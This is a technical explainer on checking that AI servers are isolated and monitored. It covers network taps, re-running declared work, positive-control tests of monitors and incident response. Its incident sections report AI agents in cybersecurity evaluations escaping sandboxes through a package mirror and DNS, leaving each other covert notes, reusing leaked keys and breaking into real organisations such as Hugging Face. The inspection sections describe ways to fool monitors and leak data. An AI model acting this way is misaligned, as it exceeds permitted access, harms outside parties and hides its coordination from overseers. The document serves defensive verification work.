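Container engines also need a helper program to make GPUs available inside a container. It runs briefly on the host with high privileges as each container starts, so periodic process lists will usually miss it. In 2024 and 2025, the security firm Wiz reported two flaws in NVIDIA's helper that could let a malicious container reach the host's files and take control of the host. NVIDIA has fixed both. The helper needs its own allowlist entry with a version number, and the node should start only container images whose hashes the operator has approved.

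### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. OpenAI's August technical report explains how the company had tried to isolate the agents. Each run had its own container, with network limits that depended on the task. The agents could install software from Artifactory, a package mirror inside OpenAI's research network, so their containers did not need to contact public sites.

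The mirror undermined this isolation in two ways. It had internet access, which OpenAI says was only for downloading and installing packages, and the agents had shared credentials that let them write files to it. In May, the agents began leaving each other notes there, which they could do without exploiting any flaw. They did exploit flaws in the mirror to reach the internet, which broke the guarantee that it would contact outside sites only to fetch packages.

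METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for a total of six days. Their account also describes a shared, unsanctioned message board (METR, 2026). In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) calls the mirror the agents' only permitted way out. That fits the stricter tasks, but according to OpenAI's report, agents on some other tasks could also browse through a controlled web cache.

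A process list from the agents' nodes would probably have looked normal for weeks, because the agents were declared workloads using tools OpenAI had given them. OpenAI's staff received other evidence several times before they recognised what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Nothing, according to Green |
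| 27 June | A network scan, which they traced to an evaluation that was using the mirror as a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | The mirror had failed under the agents' traffic, and an intruder had administrator access | Rebuilt the mirror, removed the shared credential from new jobs and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity by the mirror's accounts | Investigated, then stopped the evaluation |

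The agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask about OpenAI's own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials while investigating its own incident, and this match connected the two cases.

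The mirror also kept data from one evaluation to the next, much as an uncleared GPU does. On 19 July, agents running a different model found secret keys that earlier agents had left there and used them to regain administrator access. This broke the guarantee that a new run starts without anything from previous ones. In such a case, the operator has to clear the storage and replace the keys as well as delete the intruders' accounts.

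Agents also put their own container image in the mirror under a trusted image's name. OpenAI found no evidence that any job ran it. An allowlist that identified images by hash rather than by name would have rejected the substitute.

OpenAI later removed the mirror from these research containers and required them to run in microVMs. MicroVMs protect the host better than containers do, as The Stack explains, but they would not have stopped agents from leaving notes on a service they were all allowed to use. OpenAI says it is addressing that problem by isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services, and by adding separate network controls for the sandbox and the cluster.

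OpenAI also found that 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An operator who gives test agents only solvable tasks may therefore see few attempts to get around the isolation.

### Settings that contradicted the operator

Anthropic's isolation failed because of a simpler mistake, a misconfiguration that left test environments connected to the internet. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. All six involved test environments from an outside evaluator, Irregular. Both companies believed that these environments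 had no internet access, and Anthropic told the models so in their instructions.

The earliest incidents dated from April, and the review began on 23 July. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations when it published its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A spot check would probably have missed it too, because a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had only about a 4% chance of including one of the six. Trying to reach an outside address from inside each environment would have been a far better check. Anthropic lists careful validation of internet access before the evaluations as one measure that could have helped.

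Irregular's mistake also affected OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models broke into a real website because the fictional target in a test happened to have the same name. A single supplier's misconfiguration can therefore make several developers' isolation claims false.

The same post describes a case in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave its test agents internet access so they could download tools. It relied on instructions to keep their attacks inside simulated networks, but the instructions didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. The institute counted 19 events in which models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the intended limits. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

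Even a basic network service can give an AI agent access to the internet. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) describes an incident at OpenAI on 20 September involving DNS, the service that converts website names into network addresses. OpenAI had blocked the agent's direct access to search engines, but a misconfigured DNS server forwarded requests to the internet, and the agent used it to question a public chatbot. Monitoring detected this in less than 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and a person stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

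Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access. According to Diario TI, some outside connections remain because OpenAI needs them to run and monitor its experiments. A verifier therefore still has connections to check.

### An inventory for the example server

A list of the node's direct connections is not enough, because data can travel in several steps. Suppose an arrow from one machine to another means that the first can cause data to reach the second. OpenAI's mirror then created two paths:

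$$\text{agent A} \to \text{mirror} \to \text{internet}$$

$$\text{agent A} \to \text{mirror} \to \text{agent B}$$

Agent A could reach the internet and agent B, but only through indirect connections. A node is isolated from another machine only if no chain of connections leads from either one to the other. The verifier therefore has to list the node's own connections and those of every service it uses.

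The inventory below assumes that the example server runs one model under Kubernetes.

| Connection | What it joins to the model | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Processor caches | Other programs on the same processor | Does any code that the operator did not write, such as an agent's, run beside the model? |
| GPU memory | Earlier and current users of the GPU | What cleared the memory before this job, and is error correction on? |
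| Links between GPUs | Jobs on the other GPUs | Does one job hold all eight? |
| Eight ordinary network cards | Other servers in the cluster | Which servers can read or write this node's memory? |
| Two BlueField-3 cards | Storage and management networks | Are they acting as plain network cards, and who can change that? |
| Ten drives | Earlier users of the node | Who wiped them, and can their firmware reach memory it does not need? |
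| Management controller | Administrators, and anyone who can reach its network port | Who has logged in since the last check, and from where? |
| Kubernetes control system | Anyone who can start a pod | Who can place a privileged pod on this node? |
| Package mirror and image store | Every other job that uses them, and perhaps the internet | Can jobs write to them, and what can they contact? |
| Shared storage | Every job with access to the same folders | Who else can write to what this node reads? |
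| Credential store | Every system that the node's credentials open | What could an intruder reach with this node's credentials? |
| DNS and clock servers | Possibly outside servers | Do they forward requests beyond the cluster? |
| Logs and metrics | Monitoring systems and the people who read them | Can anyone send commands back along the same connection? |

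## Checking a cluster whose operator is not trusted

An operator checking its own node can answer that inventory's questions from its own records, but an inspector who suspects the operator cannot rely on those records, because the operator may have written them to hide something. Inspectors would face this problem under a treaty limiting AI development, when one government checks data centres that a rival controls. Process lists and attestation reports are suspect too, because they come from machines the operator controls.

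In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies work together to deceive the inspector. He argues that each side should trust only chips made in its own country. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, also says a data centre's own attestations are unlikely to be enough against a hostile state, so the inspector needs evidence from equipment outside the machines.

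### What the inspector has to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the inspector's task into four subgoals. Two of them concern machines that the inspector already knows about:

- **Subgoal 1.A:** the operator did the declared work as stated.
- **Subgoal 2.A:** the known machines did no large-scale undeclared work.

The other two subgoals are that the declared work obeys the rules (1.B) and that the operator has no hidden clusters (2.B). The isolation claim is closest to 2.A, but the inspector also has to check 1.A, because an operator that overstates its declared work can hide other work behind it. The whole system is about as strong as its weakest part, since a cheating operator needs to defeat only one subgoal.

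The paper proposes six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four subgoals at large scale, which here means thousands of AI chips running for several months.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Someone may have tampered with the chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between machines | The most complete version needs redesigned hardware |
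| Analogue sensors | Power and other physical readings, compared with re-run work | Imprecise |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spying | Other countries cannot easily check it |

### Accounting for GPU-hours

For compute accounting, the inspector can count a cluster's available GPU-hours fairly easily. The hours that the declared work needed depend on *utilisation*, the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a job achieves:

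$$\text{GPU-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per GPU-hour} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

Suppose a cluster has 1,000 GPUs, which provide 720,000 GPU-hours in 30 days. The inspector has confirmed that the declared work contains enough operations to take 270,000 GPU-hours at peak speed.

| Utilisation | GPU-hours the declared work needed | GPU-hours left over | Equivalent for the whole month |
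|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 675,000 | 45,000 | 62.5 GPUs |
| 50% | 540,000 | 180,000 | 250 GPUs |
| 60% | 450,000 | 270,000 | 375 GPUs |

If the operator claims 40% but actually reaches 50%, it has four times as much spare capacity as it admits. The inspector could guard against this by assuming 50%, but an operator that honestly reported 40% would then be unable to explain 135,000 of the GPU-hours it used.

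Utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests estimating the best utilisation that similar jobs have achieved, then helping honest operators reach it, perhaps with compensation. This would reduce false alarms, but a rival government might not want to give away its engineering knowledge.

The inspector could instead estimate the number of operations from power readings, but Kimpson and colleagues found that this gives only a loose limit. Training software also often repeats a calculation because this is faster than fetching the stored result, so the chip does more operations than the declared work requires. The inspector must either allow for these repeats, which could let the operator hide other work among them, or forbid them, which slows legitimate training.

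### Re-running declared work

The inspector re-runs a sample of declared training by starting from one saved copy of the model, repeating the training up to the next saved copy and comparing the result with that copy. For a model that serves users, the inspector re-runs some of the recorded prompts.

A matching re-run does not prove that the declared training happened. An operator could submit "training" code that overwrites the model's weights with finished values hidden in the training data. The re-run would still match, even though the GPUs had been free for something else. The inspector can make this harder by requiring the starting weights and the order of the training data to be random and not chosen by the operator. The inspector can also test whether the model remembers the data it supposedly saw last, as a model in real training tends to do.

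Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments. A random data order is also impossible when a model generates its own training data as it learns. An operator might also declare code padded with useless calculations, then skip them when running the real job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes this as harder to counter than any other way of inflating declared work.

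A re-run can also fail to match the original output even when the operator is honest. Chips round numbers as they add them, so adding in a different order can change the last digits and occasionally the model's next word. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* argues that exact re-runs are possible if the operator records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it split the work between chips and how many requests it processed together. Of these, only the number of requests changes while the model is serving users, so the extra record-keeping is small.

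### Hashing all traffic at the boundary

Re-running a sample is much more convincing if the operator cannot rewrite its records after learning which ones the inspector will check. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose fixing the records in advance with *network taps*, devices that capture the traffic on a cable. The process has five steps:

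1. Taps on every cable between the cluster and the outside world divide the traffic into groups of packets and hash each group.
2. The inspector receives and stores the hashes, while the operator stores the traffic itself.
3. The inspector later picks some hashes at random and asks for the traffic behind them.
4. The operator sends that traffic to a secure facility, with the prompts and settings needed to reproduce it.
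5. The facility re-runs the work, rebuilds the packets and compares their hash with the stored one.

In the paper's example, each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token (a word or piece of a word). If the model's first answer has 120 tokens and its second has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The operator needs both prompts to reproduce that hash.

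An operator could also hide messages in the timing of packets or in their *headers*, the addressing information attached to each. A device called an *active warden* therefore releases packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites the header fields that a sender could choose freely. Both sides contribute to the random numbers it uses, so neither can control them.

This design doesn't require both sides to trust the same chip. Simple glass splitters divide the light in the optical fibres and give each side a copy of what the other's device sends. The operator can therefore confirm that the inspector's tap sends only correct hashes.

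If a fraction $p$ of the records is false and the inspector checks $k$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

For $p = 0.1\%$ and $k = 3{,}200$, the chance of missing every false record is $0.999^{3200}$, or about 0.04, so the inspector has about a 96% chance of finding at least one. This assumes that a false record always fails the check.

| Records checked | 1% false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
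|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,200 | Almost 100% | 96% | 27% |
| 32,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 96% |

The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so checking a huge cluster takes no more samples than checking a small one. But 0.1% of a huge cluster is a lot of computing, equivalent to 100 GPUs in a cluster of 100,000 if every record represents the same amount of work. And if an intruder smuggled out a stolen message in one of a million records, 3,200 checks would have only a 0.3% chance of finding it.

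The longer an operator cheats, the more likely it is to be caught. An operator that falsifies 0.01% of its records has a 27% chance of being caught in a month with 3,200 checks, and a 98% chance over a year at that rate. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* relies on this for deterrence, because a state that wants to stay in an agreement must avoid being caught even once.

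The sampling result applies only to traffic that crosses the boundary. Hidden work that sends nothing out creates no false records, so the inspector could check every record and still miss it. Cankaya and colleagues accept this limit. Their taps are meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving, and do not directly prevent the work.

Taps between the servers inside a cluster would give more direct evidence of hidden work. However, one tap could fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds, so it would have to discard most of the data. Researchers also have not found a way to prove from such data that a cluster ran only its declared code.

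### Closing each other's gaps

Suppose the operator of the 1,000-GPU cluster secretly trains a model on 50 of its GPUs. Re-running the declared work does not reveal the training, because the declared work is genuine. The hidden training uses 36,000 GPU-hours a month, which is well within the uncertainty about utilisation. The taps record nothing suspicious as long as the hidden model stays inside the cluster.

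A memory wipe that covered every machine and drive at once would end this training run. To continue the run, the operator would need to copy the half-trained model out before the wipe and bring it back afterwards. The copy would have to pass the taps, where a random check might expose it. If the operator could not get a copy out, no hidden training run could last longer than the time between wipes.

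The taps also help after a wipe because they hash incoming traffic too, so the inspector can ask what the operator brought in. This protection is incomplete, since users' prompts and images can contain almost anything, and Cankaya and colleagues put no limit on what an operator might hide in them.

This combination works only if very little can leak out. If re-runs are not exact, the inspector has to tolerate small differences, which an operator could use to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs at full load could leak 40 megabits a second this way. At that rate, an operator could copy out a 1 TB model in under three days, so a monthly wipe would achieve little. Exact re-runs are therefore as important for the wipes as for the taps.

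Much slower leaks would still matter if the hidden work had a short answer. An operator might be able to send about 1,000 bits a day, enough for a few encryption keys, by interrupting the model's answers at chosen points and blaming hardware failures. The inspector also has to rule out routes that bypass the taps, such as radio or power-line signals. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes keeping such leaks below a few kilobits a second as much more achievable than eliminating them.

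### Confidentiality, cost and readiness

Operators may object that taps expose their models and their customers' messages. The inspector receives only hashes, which nobody can reverse, but could still guess what some of them contain. If a hash covers one token in a predictable format, the inspector can hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and look for a match. To make guessing harder, Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing larger groups of packets.

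The facility that re-runs the work needs the original data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* places it inside the operator's data centre, with only closely controlled outside connections. It contains at least three separately sourced computer systems, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each performs the same check, and a result leaves the facility only if they all agree. This avoids the need for a data centre that both sides trust. But the inspector's computer would work directly on model weights and customers' data, and Cankaya concedes that a leak of even a few bits could matter. The argument that confidential data stays protected is therefore stronger for the taps than for the re-runs.

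Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hard drives needed to store a year of output from 100,000 GPUs would cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost, even in a very wasteful format. This estimate excludes the taps, the guards and the re-running facility. Cankaya's other paper sets a target for the whole system of less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Compute accounting could be expensive, since precise readings may require a sensor on every AI chip. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

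Readiness is the most serious objection. By mid-2026, researchers and companies had built several of the parts, but not the complete system.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Taps that record traffic | Commercial devices, including 60 at the German stock exchange | Proof that simple splitters work on the fastest links inside AI clusters |
| Active warden | A version built on a programmable network switch | A version with its functions fixed in hardware |
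| Tap that needs no shared trust | A design and a slow software simulation | Any test on real hardware |
| Exact re-runs | A proof-of-concept emulator, tested on a 4-billion-parameter model | An efficient version |
| Memory wipes | Amodo's early experiments | A demonstration that timing can tell one server's memory from another's |
| Re-running facility | Similar devices for inspecting nuclear warheads | A version for AI |

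Cankaya and colleagues reply that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration tap in a few months, mostly from parts already on sale. Building it would not show that it could withstand a hostile state, and they call for specialists to attack it first. At the AViD workshop, Mauricio Baker, lead author of *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, outlined a way to avoid fitting new hardware by basing the other checks on memory challenges or proofs of erasure. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that many of the approaches discussed there are not yet ready to use at scale.

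Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner because they need no new technology. Under one proposal, an operator would regularly send employees to an office that the inspector controls, so that a visit would not mark anyone as an informant. These methods work best against large projects. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, any of whom might have reported a serious violation. But a single engineer could start an undeclared program on one node without telling anyone.

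## Testing the checks and acting on an alarm

An operator can test whether its monitors would catch that engineer's program by secretly starting a harmless one of its own. A standard US security control, which The Aerospace Corporation reproduces, applies this idea to tools that scan for malicious code. The organisation introduces known benign code, then verifies that the tools detect it and that an incident report follows. Checking for the report matters because staff can see a warning and still let the work continue, as OpenAI's staff did before the attack on Hugging Face.

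### Planting harmless processes

Each check needs a control that it ought to catch.

| Harmless control | Check it tests |
|---|---|
| A program that holds 100 MB of memory and does nothing | Process lists from the operating system and a network card |
| A program that runs for two seconds at a random time | The event recorder |
| A copy of a permitted program, started from a login session | The allowlist's fields for parent, user and control group |
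| A second copy of the declared model, answering invented prompts | GPU timing, memory and current |
| An idle program that the tester deletes from the operating system's list before the comparison | The comparison between two lists |

The last control imitates a rootkit's effect without installing one on a working server. It does not test whether a real rootkit could also mislead the network card.

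The people who watch the monitors should not know when a test is coming. A test leader from another team can choose the time and type of each test at random, and give each test process an identifier and a fixed end time. The leader should give a hash of the schedule to a third person beforehand, so that nobody can later pass off a real intruder as a test. Staff treat every alarm as real until the leader confirms the identifier. The leader has to be easy to reach, or staff could shut down a working model because of a test.

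For each control, the tester records when the process started, when a monitor flagged it, when the alert reached a person and when that person took the right action. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, criticises a scoring system for agent sandboxes for giving credit for tamper-evident logs without assessing how quickly an anomaly reaches a human.

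A monitor can pass an easy control test and still miss violations that are harder to detect. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson deliberately contaminated the recordings used to set the monitor's alarm threshold, adding 18 windows of training (90 seconds) to 340 windows of declared work. The monitor then missed every window of the hardest co-location run but still flagged at least 99.66% of openly run training, so a tester who used only open training as a control would have passed it.

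In another check, Kimpson added training to the recordings from which the monitor learns what declared work looks like. When training made up 7% of the recordings, the monitor completely missed a run that updated all of a model's weights. It still flagged every window of LoRA, a method that uses fewer resources by training a small set of added weights. Controls therefore have to resemble the hidden work they represent. The second copy of the declared model is probably the most demanding control in the table.

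### What a run of successes supports

Suppose the monitors catch all $n$ controls. If they miss a fraction $p$ of such processes, the chance of seeing no misses is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The medical paper *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact version for trials in which no patient has a side effect. The approximation is called the *rule of three* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

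| Controls, all caught | Exact upper limit on the miss rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 188 | 1.58% | 1.60% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |

The supply-current monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, so its miss rate is below about 1.6% with 95% confidence. A single miss would have raised that upper limit to about 2.5%.

The rule assumes independent trials, but these episodes may not have been independent. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, and excluding those raises the limit to 3/141, or about 2.1%. The episodes also came from only seven recordings, all made on one day. If episodes within a recording tend to succeed or fail together, the number of independent trials could be close to seven, for which the exact limit is 35%. It is safer to treat 1.6% as the best case.

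The limit also applies only to the kind of process tested. All 188 episodes were training that took turns with declared work, so they give no limit for training that shares the GPU continuously or for a program that copies messages. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule also works for subgroups such as age groups, using the number of patients in each. Likewise, 300 controls split evenly among five kinds of process support a miss rate below about 5% for each kind. The 1% figure for all 300 would apply only if real intruders used the five kinds in the same proportions, but a capable intruder would choose whichever kind the monitors miss.

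An operator can apply the rule to its ordinary records only if its monitors would have detected every intrusion. Otherwise, 90 days without a detection do not show that the daily chance of an intrusion is below 3/90. When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers checked for events, how many patients they studied and for how long. An operator needs its positive-control results to answer the first question.

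### The alarm load across a fleet

The supply-current test raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one GPU. A fleet of 1,000 servers like the example has 8,000 GPUs, which run for 192,000 GPU-hours a day. At the same rate, the fleet would raise

$$\frac{192{,}000}{8.8} \approx 22{,}000$$

false alarms a day. If each took ten minutes to examine, the operator would need about 460 people working eight-hour shifts.

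That estimate rests on a single false alarm in 8.8 hours. If false alarms occur independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 550 to 120,000 a day across the fleet. The GPU was also idle when the alarm occurred. For GPUs generating text, the test's upper limit was about six false alarms an hour, which would mean over a million a day across the fleet.

A fairly small amount of further recording would narrow this range. Suppose the operator can examine 20 false alarms a day across the fleet, or one per 9,600 GPU-hours. By the rule of three, it needs 28,800 GPU-hours of representative declared work without a false alarm to show that the rate is low enough. A hundred GPUs could provide that in 12 days.

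A *persistence rule* reduces false alarms by ignoring brief oddities. Suppose a monitor examines one window a second on each GPU and wrongly flags 1% of them, or 864 a day. If the flags were independent, a rule that required at least three flags in five consecutive windows would be met by chance about once in 100,000 times, or less than once a day. The real benefit is smaller because Kimpson's five-second windows overlap, so one odd second falls inside five consecutive windows and can set off the alarm by itself.

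Kimpson tried rules ranging from two flags in three windows to five flags in five. Every rule detected all 188 episodes, with at most two false alarms during text generation and four during idle time. Stricter rules take longer to raise an alarm and are more likely to miss short bursts of hidden work.

The operator can also look for a second signal with a different cause, such as GPU memory that no listed process accounts for. If this second check raises a false alarm 1% of the time, independently of the first monitor, requiring both signals would cut daily false alarms from 22,000 to about 220. But it would also miss more intruders. If one check catches 98% of them and the other 80%, requiring both catches about 78%. It is better to use the second signal to decide which alarms staff examine first, and to examine a random sample of the rest.

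False alarms across a fleet often share a cause. For example, a new version of the model-serving software could change the electrical current and memory use of every node on the same afternoon. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current NIST guidance, recommends tools that combine related events from several sources and filter them down to a number that people can examine. It also advises tuning monitors to reduce false alarms and misses to acceptable levels. Positive controls show whether an adjustment that silenced false alarms has also made the monitor miss real processes.

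### Responding to an unexplained process

An alarm starts an investigation but does not prove that anyone broke a rule. The operator should decide beforehand in what order to investigate. In its *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), CISA tells US federal agencies to record normal activity, and to develop and test ways of containing an intruder, before an incident happens. According to The Next Web's *The US agency that defends federal networks*, CISA's own staff had to write a response plan during an incident in 2026, when a contractor exposed the agency's passwords and cloud keys.

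For an unexplained process on a model's node, a reasonable order is:

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the process's details, program file, network connections and memory before changing anything. Record every action and who has handled each copy.
2. **Compare it with approved changes.** Check the allowlist, maintenance records and test schedule, using copies stored away from the suspect node.
3. **Stop or isolate the workload.** Disconnect the node from the network but leave the power on, and move users to another node.
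4. **Rebuild from a known state.** Reinstall the software from a verified image, replace the node's passwords and keys, and fix whatever let the process in.
5. **Search other nodes.** Look for the same file hash, connections and signs of entry, not just the same name.

The first three steps may have to overlap. If data could be leaving the node, staff should disconnect it from the network first, which leaves its memory intact. In *Managing cyber security incidents* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate makes isolation the priority once an organisation finds malicious code, and warns that switching off a system could destroy useful evidence. Nelson and colleagues suggest automating some of this work, such as halting an infected container. The operator should test the automatic stop as well as the alarm, since OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September 2026.

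The directorate notes that a rebuild, or a full restoration from a known good backup, may be the only reliable way to remove malicious code. Either would leave the node's firmware unchanged. Nelson and colleagues write that after an intrusion by a highly sophisticated attacker whose methods are not fully known, an organisation may have to replace the hardware.

Nelson and colleagues also warn that an organisation that skips the search, or searches superficially, may unknowingly let the incident continue on other machines. The search can start as soon as staff have a hash to look for. If they find several affected nodes, they should probably rebuild them together, because rebuilding one would warn an intruder on the others. For the same reason, the Australian Signals Directorate requires organisations to plan the clean-up on separate, trusted systems. It then expects closer monitoring until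 there is good evidence that the intruder has gone, such as a known point of entry, replaced credentials and a search that finds nothing new.

Most of these steps are not available to an inspector who suspects the operator. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* compares an alarm in that setting to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to further enquiries because the operator may have made an honest mistake. A dishonest operator could destroy the evidence while claiming to contain an intruder. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance that the operator may disconnect a suspect node but must leave it running until the inspector arrives.

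### Watching the process or stopping it

Staff who stop an unknown process at once may never learn who started it, what that person was looking for or where else it runs. CISA suggests that agencies with advanced teams might redirect an intruder to a decoy system to study the intruder's methods. It also suggests they might plant fake accounts and data that raise an alarm when used.

Other official guidance is more cautious. The Australian Signals Directorate allows an intrusion to continue only briefly, in limited circumstances, and after the organisation has taken legal advice and consulted the system's owners. Nelson and colleagues warn that a deliberate delay can be dangerous, because the attacker may gain more access or compromise other systems.

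For a node that holds a valuable model, the case for stopping at once is strong. At one byte per parameter, the 229-billion-parameter model in Asad and Grunseid's tests could be copied out over a 400-gigabit link in about five seconds. Staff could not react in that time, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. The operator can still learn something by disconnecting the node and then watching what the process tries to do. An intruder may notice the lost connection and erase its traces, so staff should copy the node's memory before disconnecting it if they are confident that no data is leaving.

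### Wording an assurance statement

After testing its monitors and resolving its alarms, the operator can tell customers or an inspector what it has established. Such statements are often vague. When Coder's chief executive tried to score OpenAI's test environment from public disclosures, he found the separation between the agents' computing and the host described only as "highly isolated", with no mechanism named.

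An operator might write, "Our models run in a highly isolated environment, and continuous monitoring ensures that no unauthorised process ever runs beside them." The table compares this invented statement with a more careful one, also invented, about the example server.

| Part | Vague statement | Careful statement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Our models" | One DGX B200 server, identified by serial number and reserved for one model. The statement covers Linux processes on its two main processors. |
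| Time window | "Ever" | 1 to 30 November 2026 |
| Finding | "No unauthorised process" | Apart from tests, we found one undeclared process. An engineer's copy of the metrics exporter ran for 19 minutes on 12 November. |
| Methods | "Continuous monitoring" | We recorded every process start and lost no records. Each minute, we compared the operating system's process list with one that a BlueField-3 card read from memory. Signed start-up reports show no restart during the month. |
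| Tests | None | We started 300 harmless processes, 60 of each of five kinds, without telling the monitoring staff. They caught all 300, the slowest after four minutes. For each kind, this supports a miss rate below about 5% with 95% confidence. |
| Trusted components | None named | The kernel, the processors, the security chip, the BlueField-3 card and its software, the makers of all these, and four administrators |
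| Exclusions | None | Firmware, code running inside permitted processes, leaks through shared hardware, and services on other machines |
| Who checked | Not stated | Our own security team. No outsider has repeated the checks. |

The vague statement is a claim of full isolation, or something close to it, for every model the company has ever run. One forgotten test program would make it false, and a customer can't tell what evidence supports it. The careful statement discloses an unauthorised process, but it helps a customer decide what else to ask for. A customer worried about firmware can see that the operator has not checked it, and one who distrusts the four administrators can see that the result depends on them.

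The careful statement supports the conclusion that the list was clean, with some protection against a kernel that gives false reports, but not that the node was clean. The 300 results apply to the versions that ran in November, so if the operator then installed a new kernel or changed its monitoring software, it would need new tests before making the same claim for December.
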